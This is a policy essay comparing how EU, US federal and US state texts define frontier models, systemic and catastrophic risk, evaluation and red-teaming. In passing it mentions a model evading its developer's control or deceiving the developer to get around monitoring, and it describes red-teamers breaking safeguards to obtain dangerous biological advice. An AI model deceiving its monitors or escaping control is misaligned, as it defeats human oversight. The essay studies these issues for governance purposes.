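A bigger problem is that the experts discarded comments on pending terms before looking for signs of consensus, so any agreement they found covered only the remaining terms. The pending terms included "risk", "harm" and "foundation models", which were among the most likely to provoke an argument. The experts also left 41 entries unchanged, including "evaluation", "safety" and "validation". Of these, 24 had attracted no comments and 17 had. The second edition doesn't identify the 24, so readers can't tell whether nobody objected to those three terms or somebody objected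 without success.

### What the authors can say for themselves

The experts can reasonably defend these omissions. They disclaimed complete harmonisation, called the first edition preliminary and published the pending terms. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, also thought the two sides wanted their policies to be interoperable rather than harmonised. By that standard, the experts were right to leave "importer" to the legislators, and defining "harm" in May 2023 might have done more damage than leaving it undefined.

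The list never offered common standards or compliance frameworks, but some people hoped it would lead to them. When the second edition came out, Gaurav Pal, the chief executive of the security company stackArmor, told Nextgov that he saw the potential for "one set of standards and compliance frameworks". Margrethe Vestager, then the European Commission's executive vice president for digital policy, was more restrained. She said future work would focus on tangible results such as benchmarks and methodologies, which suggests that she, at least, didn't see more definitions as the next step.

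Sceptics expected the disputed terms to be missing or vague, and on that narrow question they predicted the outcome best. The list omits "risk", "harm", "incident" and "foundation models", and its definition of "Trustworthy AI" joins two accounts without explaining how they fit together. The charge that the list covers up disagreement is unfair to the first edition, whose annex is practically a catalogue of terms the two sides were not ready to agree on. The charge is more justified against the second edition, in which the experts dropped the annex and the side-by-side columns and announced an emerging consensus.

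The legal argument for separate definitions explains the gaps of 2023 at least as well as the sceptics' argument does, and becomes less convincing only in 2024. People who favour starting with definitions can cite "AI system" in support, and perhaps "safety" if the experts argued about it. The list provides little evidence for or against starting with test methods, because the experts didn't try their definitions on any test results.

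Better evidence could change some of this. Minutes or drafts from the expert group might show that the EU defended its accident wording for "safety" and then gave it up for a reason, which would mean the list settled more than its final text reveals. They might equally show that the experts discussed "risk" in early 2024 and couldn't agree, which would confirm the sceptics' suspicion. A third edition that defined "harm" precisely enough to classify those twelve partial answers would matter more than either finding, especially if the wording came from neither government's existing law.

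## Frontier model and systemic risk: whether one word covers the same things

The EU–US list defines neither "frontier model" nor "systemic risk". Definitions have come instead from officials and companies at a summit, EU legislators, a US president and the legislatures of three US states. Some of these definitions use nearly identical wording. Applying each definition to a few real models and a hypothetical disaster helps show whether they also cover the same models and dangers.

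The definitions identify models by their capabilities or by the amount of computation used to train them. Under some laws, a developer's revenue then determines whether it has the heavier duties.

### Definitions by capability

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. The commitments are voluntary. According to *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, a 2024 note by the law firm Freshfields, "frontier AI" at the summit meant highly capable general-purpose models or systems that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced AI models".

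The EU AI Act has almost the same phrase. Article 3, as the European Commission reproduces it, defines "high-impact capabilities" as those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. A general-purpose AI model is, roughly, one that can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks and that other companies can build into their products. If it also has high-impact capabilities, it is a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk", and its developer has extra duties.

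This kind of definition keeps up with the technology without being revised. But applying it requires measuring capabilities, and it doesn't specify how. It is unclear, for example, whether a model that scores 78 on a test "matches" the best model, which scores 80. The set of covered models also changes with every release. OpenAI's GPT-4 was at the frontier when it came out in March 2023 and is now far behind it, though its capabilities haven't declined. Developers can't know before training whether a model will qualify.

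The companies at Seoul didn't agree on how much risk is too much either. Tech Monitor reported that the thresholds had no common and precise definition, and that each firm would define "severe risks" for its own models. Governments said they would develop proposals on severe risks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, but the declaration from that summit contains no thresholds.

### Definitions by compute

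Legislators dealt with the measurement problem by adding a compute threshold. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its developer used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations to train it (European Commission, *Article 51*). The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) estimated that such a training run cost tens of millions of euros and said that only a handful of companies were developing models with systemic risk.

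The threshold creates only a presumption of systemic risk. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a developer whose model passes the threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks, but may argue that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones. If the Commission agrees, the extra duties stop. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

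The Commission's non-binding guidelines use a lower compute threshold, 10²³ FLOP, to help identify general-purpose models. To meet the criterion, a model must also be able to generate language, or images or video from text. The Commission describes 10²³ FLOP as the compute typically used to train a model with one billion parameters on a large dataset. By the formula given earlier (6 × parameters × tokens), such a model would need about 17 trillion training tokens to reach the threshold. Some models that meet the criterion may not be general-purpose, while others may be general-purpose without meeting it.

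The usual American compute threshold is ten times the one at which the EU presumes systemic risk. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required companies to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but state legislators kept the figure. California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations. It defines a foundation model as one trained on broad data, designed for generality of output and adaptable to many tasks.

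New York and Illinois use the same threshold as California. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and a rewritten version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The rewritten bill from the New York State Senate (2026) repeats California's definition of a frontier model almost word for word, and so does the version of SB 315 in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls the thresholds in the three laws "materially identical". The match was deliberate, as CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances* reported that lawmakers, urged on by industry lobbyists, wanted a "de facto" national standard.

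Three legislatures agreed on a definition by copying, and none of them needed an expert group or a shared glossary. Companies' preference for one rule over three probably helped.

### What the compute figure misses

Developers keep getting more capable models out of the same amount of compute. The AI Act requires the Commission to amend its thresholds when better algorithms or hardware make that necessary, but the threshold of 10²⁵ floating-point operations was still in the text consolidated on 27 July 2026. California's legislators acknowledged in SB 53 that models behind the frontier, or from smaller companies, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that another law may then be needed.

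Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a large one, can produce a dangerous model for far less than the large one cost to train. In the original RAISE Act, the New York State Senate addressed this by defining a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a compute cost above $100 million, or as a model produced from such a model by distillation. The rewritten act brings New York's definition into line with its neighbours', but it has no separate provision for distilled models and so covers less of the problem.

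The definitions also differ on specialised models. Executive Order 14110 had a lower threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as genomes. It would have covered a model trained on such data with 10²⁴ operations to design viruses. None of the three state laws covers that model, because 10²⁴ is below their thresholds. The model might also fall outside the EU's category, since a model that only designs viruses can hardly do a wide range of distinct tasks.

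The laws also count compute differently when one company modifies another's model. Suppose a start-up takes an open model that the original developer trained with 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations, and trains it further with 6 × 10²⁵, or 40% of the original compute. Under the Commission's guidelines, anyone who adds more than a third of the original compute becomes the provider of the modified model, so the start-up has duties in the EU. In California, the modified model is a frontier model because its total of 2.1 × 10²⁶ is above the 10²⁶ threshold. But California defines a "frontier developer" as a person who has used enough computing power to meet that threshold. On the most natural reading, the start-up isn't one, because it used only 6 × 10²⁵ itself.

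The units also differ slightly, because the American laws count both integer and floating-point operations, while the AI Act counts only floating-point operations. Developers train large models mostly in floating point, so the difference has little effect for now, but it would matter if integer training became common.

### Definitions by revenue

The three states use revenue to decide who has the heavier duties. A "large frontier developer" is one that, with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. In California, only these companies must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and summaries of their risk assessments. Other frontier developers must publish little more than basic facts, such as a model's release date, languages and intended uses.

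According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025), legislators narrowed SB 53 in response to opponents' concerns by raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and excluding foundation models below the compute threshold. New York originally used a different test. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025) describes the original "large developer" as one that had spent over $100 million in total on compute for training frontier models.

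New York's original test would have covered a company that the revenue test misses. A two-year-old laboratory might raise $5 billion from investors and spend $500 million on a training run of 3 × 10²⁶ operations before it has any customers. Its model would be a frontier model, but the laboratory would not be a large frontier developer, because it has no revenue. The usual reason for exempting small firms is that compliance is expensive, which is not very persuasive for a firm that can afford such a training run. A model's dangers don't depend on its developer's sales, and the AI Act has no revenue test for classifying models.

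### Two models under every rule

The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations and that training xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, took about 4.6 × 10²⁶, or about 23 times as many.

| Rule | Threshold | Status | GPT-4 | Grok-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU guideline, general-purpose model | 10²³ | In use, not binding | Above | Above |
| EU presumption of systemic risk | 10²⁵ | In force | Above | Above |
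| US Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶ | Revoked | Below | Above |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ | In force | Below | Above |
| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | From 1 January 2027 | Below | Above |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10²⁶ | From 1 January 2027 | Below | Above |

Under the Seoul wording, a frontier model must match the capabilities of the most advanced models. That now excludes both GPT-4 and Grok-3, because newer models have overtaken them. The EU's presumption covers both models, and the American threshold covers one.

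These are outside estimates, and large enough errors in them would change the table. GPT-4's true figure would have to be five times Epoch's estimate to reach the American threshold, and Grok-3's would have to be less than a quarter of its estimate to fall below it. Halving the estimate for GPT-4 would bring it down to the EU threshold of 10²⁵.

A model can be above a threshold without its developer having a duty today. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025, including both of these models if they are still on sale. OpenAI could also argue that GPT-4 is no longer among the most advanced models. In California, xAI didn't have to publish a transparency report when it released Grok-3, because SB 53 took effect almost a year later. But training Grok-3 makes xAI a frontier developer, and probably a large one, since revenue from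 its social network X counts.

Llama-3.1 405B, which three institutes tested in the first joint exercise, falls between the two thresholds. Meta reported in its 2024 paper on the Llama 3 models that training took 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. The EU therefore presumes that the model has systemic risk, but California doesn't class it as a frontier model. This difference didn't hinder the institutes' test, which didn't depend on how the model was classified.

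There seems to be no comparable public estimate for the closed frontier models of 2026. Their developers know the figures, but an outsider can't fill in the table for these models, and good performance doesn't prove that a model was trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A compute threshold therefore lets developers classify a model without testing it, but is much harder for anyone else to apply, including a foreign government.

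### Systemic risk in the AI Act and elsewhere

The AI Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models that has a significant impact on the EU market. The impact can come from the models' reach, or from actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The risk must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, from the developer through the companies that build on the model to their customers.

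That is broad, so the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice narrows it. Developers can follow this voluntary code to show they comply with the Act. Its safety chapter (European Commission, 2025) adopts the Act's definition. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists the four risks that developers must always assess under the Code: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; offensive cyber capabilities; and harmful manipulation. Developers must also look for other risks, and ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) gives major accidents, threats to critical sectors and harm to democratic processes as examples.

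The central cases were different a year earlier, although the legal definition was the same. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) surveyed 76 experts about 27 ways of reducing systemic risk, using four categories from the AI Act. One was harmful bias and discrimination, which isn't among the Code's four compulsory risks. A developer can still identify bias as a risk to fundamental rights, but now has to decide to look for it.

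Outside AI, "systemic risk" is mostly a financial term. The 2010 EU regulation that set up the European Systemic Risk Board defines it as a risk of disruption in the financial system that could seriously damage the wider economy. The standard example is a bank that fails and brings down others that had lent it money. "Systemic" there describes how harm spreads through connected institutions, whereas in the AI Act it has more to do with the scale of the harm and the kind of model behind it. Under the Code, one person using a model to make a pathogen is a systemic risk, even if no network of institutions fails.

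The International AI Safety Report, which independent experts write for a large group of governments, uses "systemic risk" in a third way. The 2026 edition divides risks into misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks, which are the effects of widespread use, such as those on jobs and people's autonomy. It puts biological weapons under misuse, whereas the Code includes weapons in its four compulsory systemic risks and does not mention jobs there.

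These differences cause few problems as long as people know about them, because bankers and AI regulators rarely have to fill in the same forms. The Code and the report are more likely to confuse people because they cover the same models and share many readers.

### Catastrophic risk in the American states

The three states avoid the word "systemic" and regulate "catastrophic risk". Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds their definitions "virtually identical". Under California's text, a risk has to pass several tests:

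1. It is foreseeable and material, and it comes from a developer's developing, storing, using or deploying a frontier model.
2. It would contribute materially to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to property.
3. The harm would arise from a single incident.
4. In that incident, the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; or carries out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder, assault, extortion or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evades the control of its developer or user.

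The definition excludes risks from information already publicly accessible in similar form from a source other than a foundation model, and risks from lawful activity of the federal government. It also excludes harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

This definition is much more precise than the EU's and also much narrower. If a chatbot gives 60 people dangerous medical advice over a year and all of them die, the deaths are not legally a catastrophe because each is a separate incident. If a criminal directs a model step by step through an attack on a hospital network, the part about cyberattacks doesn't cover it, however many patients die, because a human is overseeing the attack.

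### An election under both definitions

Suppose somebody uses a very capable model to hold ten million private conversations with voters in the week before an election. The model works out what each person cares about and persuades many of them that their polling station has moved or that their candidate has withdrawn. Some 200,000 people who meant to vote stay at home, but nobody is hurt and nothing is damaged.

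In the EU this looks like a clear case of systemic risk. The model manipulates people at scale, which is one of the Code's four compulsory risks, and it harms a democratic process. Under California's definition it isn't a catastrophic risk, because nobody dies and no property is lost. Even if riots followed and killed 60 people, it still wouldn't qualify, because the model would not have helped with a weapon, escaped control or committed any of the listed crimes.

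A developer could contest the European answer. Systemic risk has to be specific to high-impact capabilities, and if an older model could have run the same campaign, the risk is arguably not specific to the newest models. A tester would therefore have to compare the model with older ones to determine whether the definition applies.

California's law also covers some cases that the EU's AI Act may miss. An unreleased model that evades its developer's control and causes 60 deaths would meet the Californian definition, and large developers must send California summaries of their assessments of such risks from internal use. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. If the developer never meant to sell the model in Europe, the Act probably doesn't apply.

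The Code and California also differ on when a company has to report an incident. If thieves copy a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) and nobody is hurt, a company that follows the Code reports the theft within five days as a serious cybersecurity breach. California counts stolen weights as a "critical safety incident" only if the theft results in death or bodily injury. But California does require a report when a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, if this shows materially increased catastrophic risk, even if no harm follows. The US–China dialogue has the same difficulty with the word "incident", but here both definitions are public.

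Neither SB 53 nor the Code sets how likely a disaster must be before a developer has to act. SB 53 requires large developers to define their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and under the Code, developers write their own criteria for whether a systemic risk is acceptable. Two companies could assess the same danger under the same law and set different limits, much as the Seoul signatories can.

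### Whether a crosswalk is enough

One reply is that the boundaries differ because the laws have different purposes, and that nobody needs to move them. The EU wants to protect a whole market, including its citizens' rights. California's legislators wanted what the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee called a "very light-touch approach" to the developers of the most powerful and expensive models. A single definition would serve one of these purposes badly. On this view, a crosswalk between the definitions is enough, because a reader who knows both can translate.

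For the compute thresholds this is largely right. Every model above 10²⁶ is also above 10²⁵, so if a company reports a frontier model in California, a European official can infer that the EU's presumption applies too, provided the company sells the model in Europe and trained it in floating point. The inference doesn't work the other way, as GPT-4 and Llama-3.1 405B show, but one line in a crosswalk can cover that. The EU and California don't need to adopt the same threshold to understand each other.

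The capability definitions are harder to put in such a table because they have no number to translate. Somebody has to test a model to find out whether it matches the most advanced ones. The Commission can also overrule the EU threshold in either direction, so the table would need an up-to-date column for the Commission's decision on each model.

Here is how a crosswalk for the dangers might look, starting from the Code's four compulsory risks:

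| Risk in the EU Code | "Catastrophic risk" in California, New York and Illinois |
|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Covered if the model gives expert-level help and the harm is large enough |
| Loss of control | Covered if the model evades control and the harm is large enough |
| Cyber offence | Covered if the model acts without meaningful human oversight and the harm is large enough |
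| Harmful manipulation | No equivalent |

When a European official receives a risk assessment that a developer wrote for California, the part on biological weapons may save some work. The part on cyberattacks may leave out attacks that a human directs. The assessment has no part on manipulation, so someone in Europe has to assess that risk from scratch.

A crosswalk therefore lets a government understand another's documents, but not always use them in place of its own. It can do so when one definition contains the other or when both depend on the same measurement. When only one definition includes a danger, the crosswalk can show that an assessment is missing, but someone still has to carry it out. A common definition would help in that case only if it led developers to assess the extra danger, which would require changing the law.

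### Evidence that would settle it

How much the tenfold gap between the thresholds matters in practice depends on which models fall within it. The AI Office receives notifications of models above 10²⁵, and large frontier developers will have to register in New York and Illinois. Anyone could compare the two sets of records if the AI Office published its list. If the same few companies appeared in both, the gap would affect mostly older models and hardly any firms. If many companies were covered only in Europe, "most advanced" would mean different things in Europe and the United States.

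California's Department of Technology must review the state's definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after. It must consider the thresholds in international standards and federal law, and whether outsiders can verify that a model is covered. If it recommends a different threshold or a capability test, its reasons would show whether other governments' definitions influenced the decision.

The best evidence on whether the two terms cover the same dangers would be two assessments of one model by the same developer, one for California and one for the EU. SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, and companies that follow the Code publish summaries of their model reports where that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. If a company sends both governments the same document, and it covers manipulation, the legal definitions matter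 less than they seem to. If only the European version covers manipulation, the two governments have different information about the same model.

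## Evaluation and red-teaming: whether one word names one activity

Two governments worried about the same danger from the same model may do quite different things when they "evaluate" or "red-team" the model. Officials have defined each word several times, and some exercises count as evaluation or red-teaming under one definition but not another.

### Checking against a requirement, or finding out

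To test eyesight, a driving examiner in Britain checks only whether the candidate can read a number plate from 20 metres. An optician has the same person read smaller and smaller letters until they fail. Both would say they had tested the person's eyesight, but only the examiner needs a requirement to test against. The optician would learn something even if there were no law about driving.

The EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council used "evaluation" in the examiner's sense, defining it by how far an entity "meets its specified criteria". An ISO/IEC standard on software life-cycle processes had used the same wording in 2008. This definition suits a program that a customer has ordered, because the contract lists what the program must do. The EU–US experts similarly defined TEVV, their umbrella term for testing, as a framework for determining that a system meets its design specifications and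 is sufficient for its intended use.

No contract specifies how much a language model is allowed to help with a cyberattack. Its developer may not have intended it to have that ability at all, and a tester mostly wants to know how far the ability goes. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science therefore uses "evaluation" to mean measurement. It describes an evaluation as a "set of tasks presented to a model", which needs no pass mark, and its members say that capability evaluations aim to measure what the model can do in a certain area.

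The EU–US wording could cover both senses if "criteria" can mean a marking scheme. A model that answers 60% of the questions correctly would then have met the criterion of correctness to that extent, and most benchmarks would fall under the definition. This is a fair reading, but the definition refers to an entity's *own* specified criteria, which sounds more like a product specification than an exam paper. The reading also excludes open-ended probing, where testers don't know in advance what they are looking for.

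The experts didn't keep to their definition either. In the second edition, the EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council explains that one mistake in preparing data makes a model look good "while evaluating the model on the test set", where "evaluating" means only measuring performance.

The EU's AI Act includes both senses of "evaluation" but doesn't define the term. Developers of high-risk systems, such as hiring software, must test them against metrics and thresholds set beforehand. Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must carry out "model evaluation", including adversarial testing, to identify and reduce those risks. Under the Code of Practice, part of that work is open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour. The Code's requirements for this work apply to the test itself. The Network points out that an evaluation must have internal validity (the result isn't an accident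 of the set-up), external validity (it holds outside the test) and reproducibility.

When the UK government introduced its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, it wrote that the institute's evaluations would not aim to designate any system as safe.

American usage has changed in the same way. In its notice of the draft AI 800-2, NIST treats automated benchmark tests as one type of evaluation, acknowledges that they can't meet every evaluation objective, and expects to write guidelines for other types. NIST (2026) now describes a TEVV method as a way of assessing an AI system's "real-world impact and outcomes", which goes well beyond checking the system against a specification. The EU–US entry for TEVV still gives the old meaning.

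The standards bodies start from software testing. In November 2025, ISO/IEC published a technical specification that applies an existing series of software-testing standards to AI systems, with testers choosing their techniques according to the system's risks (ISO/IEC, 2025). NIST has published an outline for an overarching standard on TEVV, which it wants to fit together with the ISO/IEC standards on AI testing. A committee that took up the outline could separate the two senses of "evaluation", or at least give each its own name.

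The difference matters most to people who read only the headline. Readers who think of an evaluation as an exam will infer a verdict from "The institute evaluated Model X". Since the model is on sale, they will assume that it passed, even if the institute only measured it and reached no verdict.

A tester can turn a measurement into a check by choosing a requirement. The Singapore AI Safety Institute suggests two ways to choose one when no universal standard exists. One is to name failures that are unacceptable however well the system does otherwise, then fix the system and retest it until they stop. The other is to compare the system with its earlier versions, with people doing the same job or with similar products. The advice is sensible, but two testers who follow it can choose different requirements and reach opposite verdicts from the same measurements.

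### The model or the product

Testers also differ in whether they test a model or a whole system. The EU–US experts define a model as a core component of an AI system. The Singapore AI Safety Institute compares the model to an engine and the system to the complete product, with its filters, its sources of information and perhaps the ability to act. The same weakness shows up differently depending on what is tested. A model on its own might invent a historical fact, a customer-service chatbot built on it might invent a refund policy, and an agent might pay out the wrong refund.

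Suppose that a bare model gives harmful answers to 20 of 100 requests, and that the finished product has a filter that blocks 17 of those 20. Then

failure rate of the model = 20 / 100 = 20%

failure rate of the product = (20 − 17) / 100 = 3%.

If one government tests a model alone and another tests a product built on it, the first can report a 20% failure rate and the second 3% without either making a mistake. A product can also be less safe than the model inside it. If the developer adds a search tool, for example, the product may find and pass on harmful information that the model never learned, and so fail on requests that the model alone couldn't answer.

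A test's name doesn't reliably show whether somebody tested a model or a system. NIST AI 700-2 (NIST, 2025) reports on an evaluation in a pilot programme called ARIA. Its glossary defines the three kinds of test used, but not "evaluation" itself. "Model testing" means putting a fixed set of prompts to an application, so in the Singapore institute's terms it is a test of a system. "Red teaming" means checking whether an application keeps to its guardrails under adversarial prompting or stress testing by people. "Field testing" means observing what happens when people use the application realistically.

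NIST applied all three kinds of test to applications that plan trips, discuss television series without giving away the plot, and suggest meals. In its example results, the scores depend heavily on the kind of test. They measure risks to validity and reliability on a scale up to 10, where a higher score means greater risk.

| | Trip planner | TV guide | Meal planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
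| Red teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field testing | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
| Combined score | 2.88 | 4.29 | 6.30 |

NIST warns against comparing one application with another, because each had a different task. Scores within a column can still be compared, and a different kind of test gives the worst score in each column. The combined score is the worst of the three. A government that had only red-teamed the meal planner would have reported 3.39, and one that had only run the fixed prompts would have reported 6.30. I would not rely on the exact figures, since the meal planner's fixed set has just eight prompts, but the gap is large.

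NIST took its definition of validation from ISO 9000, the quality-management standard, and the EU–US list defines the term in nearly the same way. Under that definition, validation is confirmation that the requirements for an intended use have been met. For the pilot, NIST redefined it as the *degree* to which an application's output met those requirements. So even within the examiner's tradition, testers have begun to report a score instead of a confirmation.

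### How red-teaming changed its target

The idea of a red team came to AI from the military and cybersecurity, where a friendly group plays the enemy. The EU–US experts kept close to that origin in their final text, which defines a red team as a group authorised to emulate an adversary's attack "against an enterprise's security posture", often to help find and fix vulnerabilities. Because the target is an organisation, the definition would cover a team that tried to steal a model's weights from a company's servers, but not one that tried to prompt a model to give dangerous advice.

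The European column of the first edition had a wider definition, in which an independent group "challenges an organisation to improve its effectiveness" by taking an adversary's role. The experts kept the European sentence about vulnerabilities and took the rest from a US government security glossary, so the wider idea disappeared.

In October 2023, Executive Order 14110 changed the target of red-teaming from the organisation to the AI system. It defined AI red-teaming as a structured effort to find a system's flaws and vulnerabilities, including harmful or discriminatory outputs and risks of misuse. The definition had legal consequences because the order required developers of the largest models to report their red-team test results to the government. The EU–US experts published their second edition about five months later and left the old entry unchanged.

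The order is no longer in force, but the main sentence of its definition remains in NIST's glossary. The entry for *artificial intelligence red-teaming* describes "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system" and cites a NIST publication on secure software development as its source. The EU–US experts took their narrower definition of a red team from the same glossary. Counting the meaning used in the ARIA report, NIST has at least three official meanings for the word.

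The ARIA meaning is narrower in a different way, because the tester needs a written guardrail to break. NIST defines a guardrail as a rule about what an application may share and what it must withhold, and counts a violation in either direction. Its red-teamers could succeed by getting the TV guide to reveal a plot twist or to withhold harmless facts about an actor's other series. NIST used plot twists as a stand-in for private or dangerous information. Even with written guardrails, the people who marked the conversations recorded "unable to determine" in 111 (15%) of the 741 initial judgements on whether a guardrail had been violated.

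Other institutes distinguish evaluation from red-teaming differently. A 2024 guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute describes red-teaming as a way to check, from an attacker's viewpoint, how well an organisation's arrangements and countermeasures for AI safety work, so the focus is still partly on the organisation. In the British institute's account of its methods from the same year, experts spend time with a model to test its capabilities and break its safeguards. The AI Act uses "adversarial testing" as the general term and gives red-teaming as an example.

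| Definition | Target | Tester | Aim | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU–US list, 2023 | An organisation's security | Authorised group posing as an attacker | Find and fix security weaknesses | Not specified |
| Executive Order 14110, 2023 (revoked) | An AI system | Usually a dedicated red team, often working with the developer | Find flaws, harmful outputs and risks of misuse | Reports to the government for the largest models |
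| UK institute, 2024 | A model and its safeguards | Experts in the relevant field | Test capabilities and break safeguards | Findings on both |
| Japan's guide, 2024 | An AI system and its protective arrangements | Specialists in attacks and in the relevant field | Check that countermeasures work | Report and plan for improvements |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | A general-purpose model with systemic risk | The developer or outsiders | Identify and reduce systemic risks | Documentation |
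| NIST AI 700-2, 2025 | An application with written guardrails | Human testers | Make the guardrails fail | Marked conversations, questionnaires and risk scores |
| The Network, 2026 | AI systems | Not specified, and sometimes automated | Identify vulnerabilities | Not specified |

Some researchers think red-teaming lost something when its focus moved from the organisation to the model. According to *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025), red-teaming in other fields often reveals organisational gaps that can lead to system failures, and testers of generative AI could learn from it. If a chatbot gives dangerous advice and nobody at the company reads the reports about it, a team that tests only the chatbot will find the bad advice but miss the unread reports.

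A common definition may come from SC 42. In April 2025 ISO/IEC registered ISO/IEC 42119-7, a project for guidance on red-teaming all types of AI systems. The guidance is to include "definitions and terminology specific to red teaming in AI contexts". DIN's *Artificial intelligence* lists a joint group of the AI and software-engineering committees as responsible for the project. In a related project on generative systems that take and produce text, ISO/IEC treats red-teaming as one method of assessing quality, and includes safety in quality.

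That is a broad use of the word, but readers may understand it more narrowly. SmartCitiesWorld's *Singapore puts forward standard for testing GenAI systems*, which reported on the related project, described red-teaming as "where ethical hackers simulate cyberattacks". That description fits the EU–US list better than it fits a standard for assessing chatbots.

### A hypothetical: two weeks with eight biologists

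In this invented example, a government institute invites eight outside biologists to spend ten working days trying to get dangerous biological advice from a new model. The developer has switched off the product's filters, so any refusals come from the model's own training. The institute hasn't set a pass mark or written down what the model may share. The biologists hold 400 conversations, making up their questions as they go. They judge that six answers would substantially help someone with bad intentions.

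| Definition | Does the exercise count? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Evaluation", EU–US list | No | Nobody specified criteria for the model |
| "Evaluation", the Network's glossary | Doubtful | Improvised conversations are hardly a set of tasks |
| "Model evaluation", EU Code of Practice | Yes | Red-teaming is one of the methods it lists |
| "Red-team", EU–US list | No | Nobody attacked an organisation's security |
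| Red-teaming, Executive Order 14110 | Yes | The experts looked for risks of misuse in an AI system |
| Red-teaming, UK institute | Yes | Experts tested the model's capabilities and its refusals |
| Red-teaming, Japan's guide | Partly | Some of the countermeasures were switched off |
| Red-teaming, NIST AI 700-2 | No | There was no written guardrail to break |
| "Adversarial testing", EU AI Act | Probably | The activity fits, but the duty to do it is the developer's |

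The Network's row is doubtful because its members use "evaluation" inconsistently. They define it as a set of tasks, but they also list red-team testing and studies of human users among the types of evaluation that their guidance leaves out.

Suppose the institute announces only that it "red-teamed Model X and found six failures in 400 attempts". An official abroad who knows the word from cybersecurity might think the institute had tested the company's defences, which it had not, and that the model's weights are fairly safe from theft. Another official might assume the institute tested the finished product and keep it off the market, although the filters might have stopped all six answers.

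The number can mislead too. Six in 400 is 1.5%, which looks like the chance that a request gets dangerous advice. But the biologists learned as they went. Say that all six successes came in the last two days, after one of them had found an approach that worked:

| Period | Conversations | Dangerous answers | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days 1 to 8 | 320 | 0 | 0% |
| Days 9 and 10 | 80 | 6 | 7.5% |
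| All ten days | 400 | 6 | 1.5% |

If the institute had stopped after one week, it would have reported no failures in 200 attempts. Statisticians have a rule of thumb for such results: if none of *n* independent attempts succeeds, the true rate is probably below 3/*n*. Here that gives

3 / 200 = 1.5%.

In the last two days the rate was five times that. The rule doesn't apply here because it assumes that each attempt is a random draw, whereas a red team deliberately changes its approach until something works. The number of failures depends on the testers' skill and patience as well as on the model. If a second country's team found 30 failures in 400 attempts, its model might be worse, or its biologists might have found an approach that worked on the second day.

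A benchmark with fixed questions doesn't have this problem, but it would miss whatever the biologists found by improvising. These differences are a good reason to run both and report their results separately.

### Academic schemes, and who took them up

*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) offers governments a way to describe tests by their parts instead of relying on the labels. It divides a test into seven parts: what it targets, the task, the thing tested, the inputs, how the outputs are judged, the measurement and the analysis. The framework deliberately uses existing terms rather than a new taxonomy. The researchers want to help public bodies scrutinise and compare evaluations, and they tried the framework out on three papers.

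The framework handles the biologists' exercise fairly well. The target is the ability to give dangerous biological advice, and the task is open-ended and runs over several turns. The system tested is a particular version of the model with the filters off. The inputs come from people who react to the model's answers and also judge them, and the only measurement is a count, with no baseline. A foreign official with this description could avoid every mistake above without knowing whether the institute called the exercise an evaluation or red-teaming. In this framework red-teaming is mainly a way of producing inputs, so the argument about its definition matters less.

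Carro and colleagues leave out studies that measure the effects of AI on people in real settings. This is a gap for the example, because whether six answers are dangerous depends on how much they would help somebody, which the biologists could only estimate. The framework is also purely descriptive, so two institutes could fill it in perfectly and still have results that nobody can compare.

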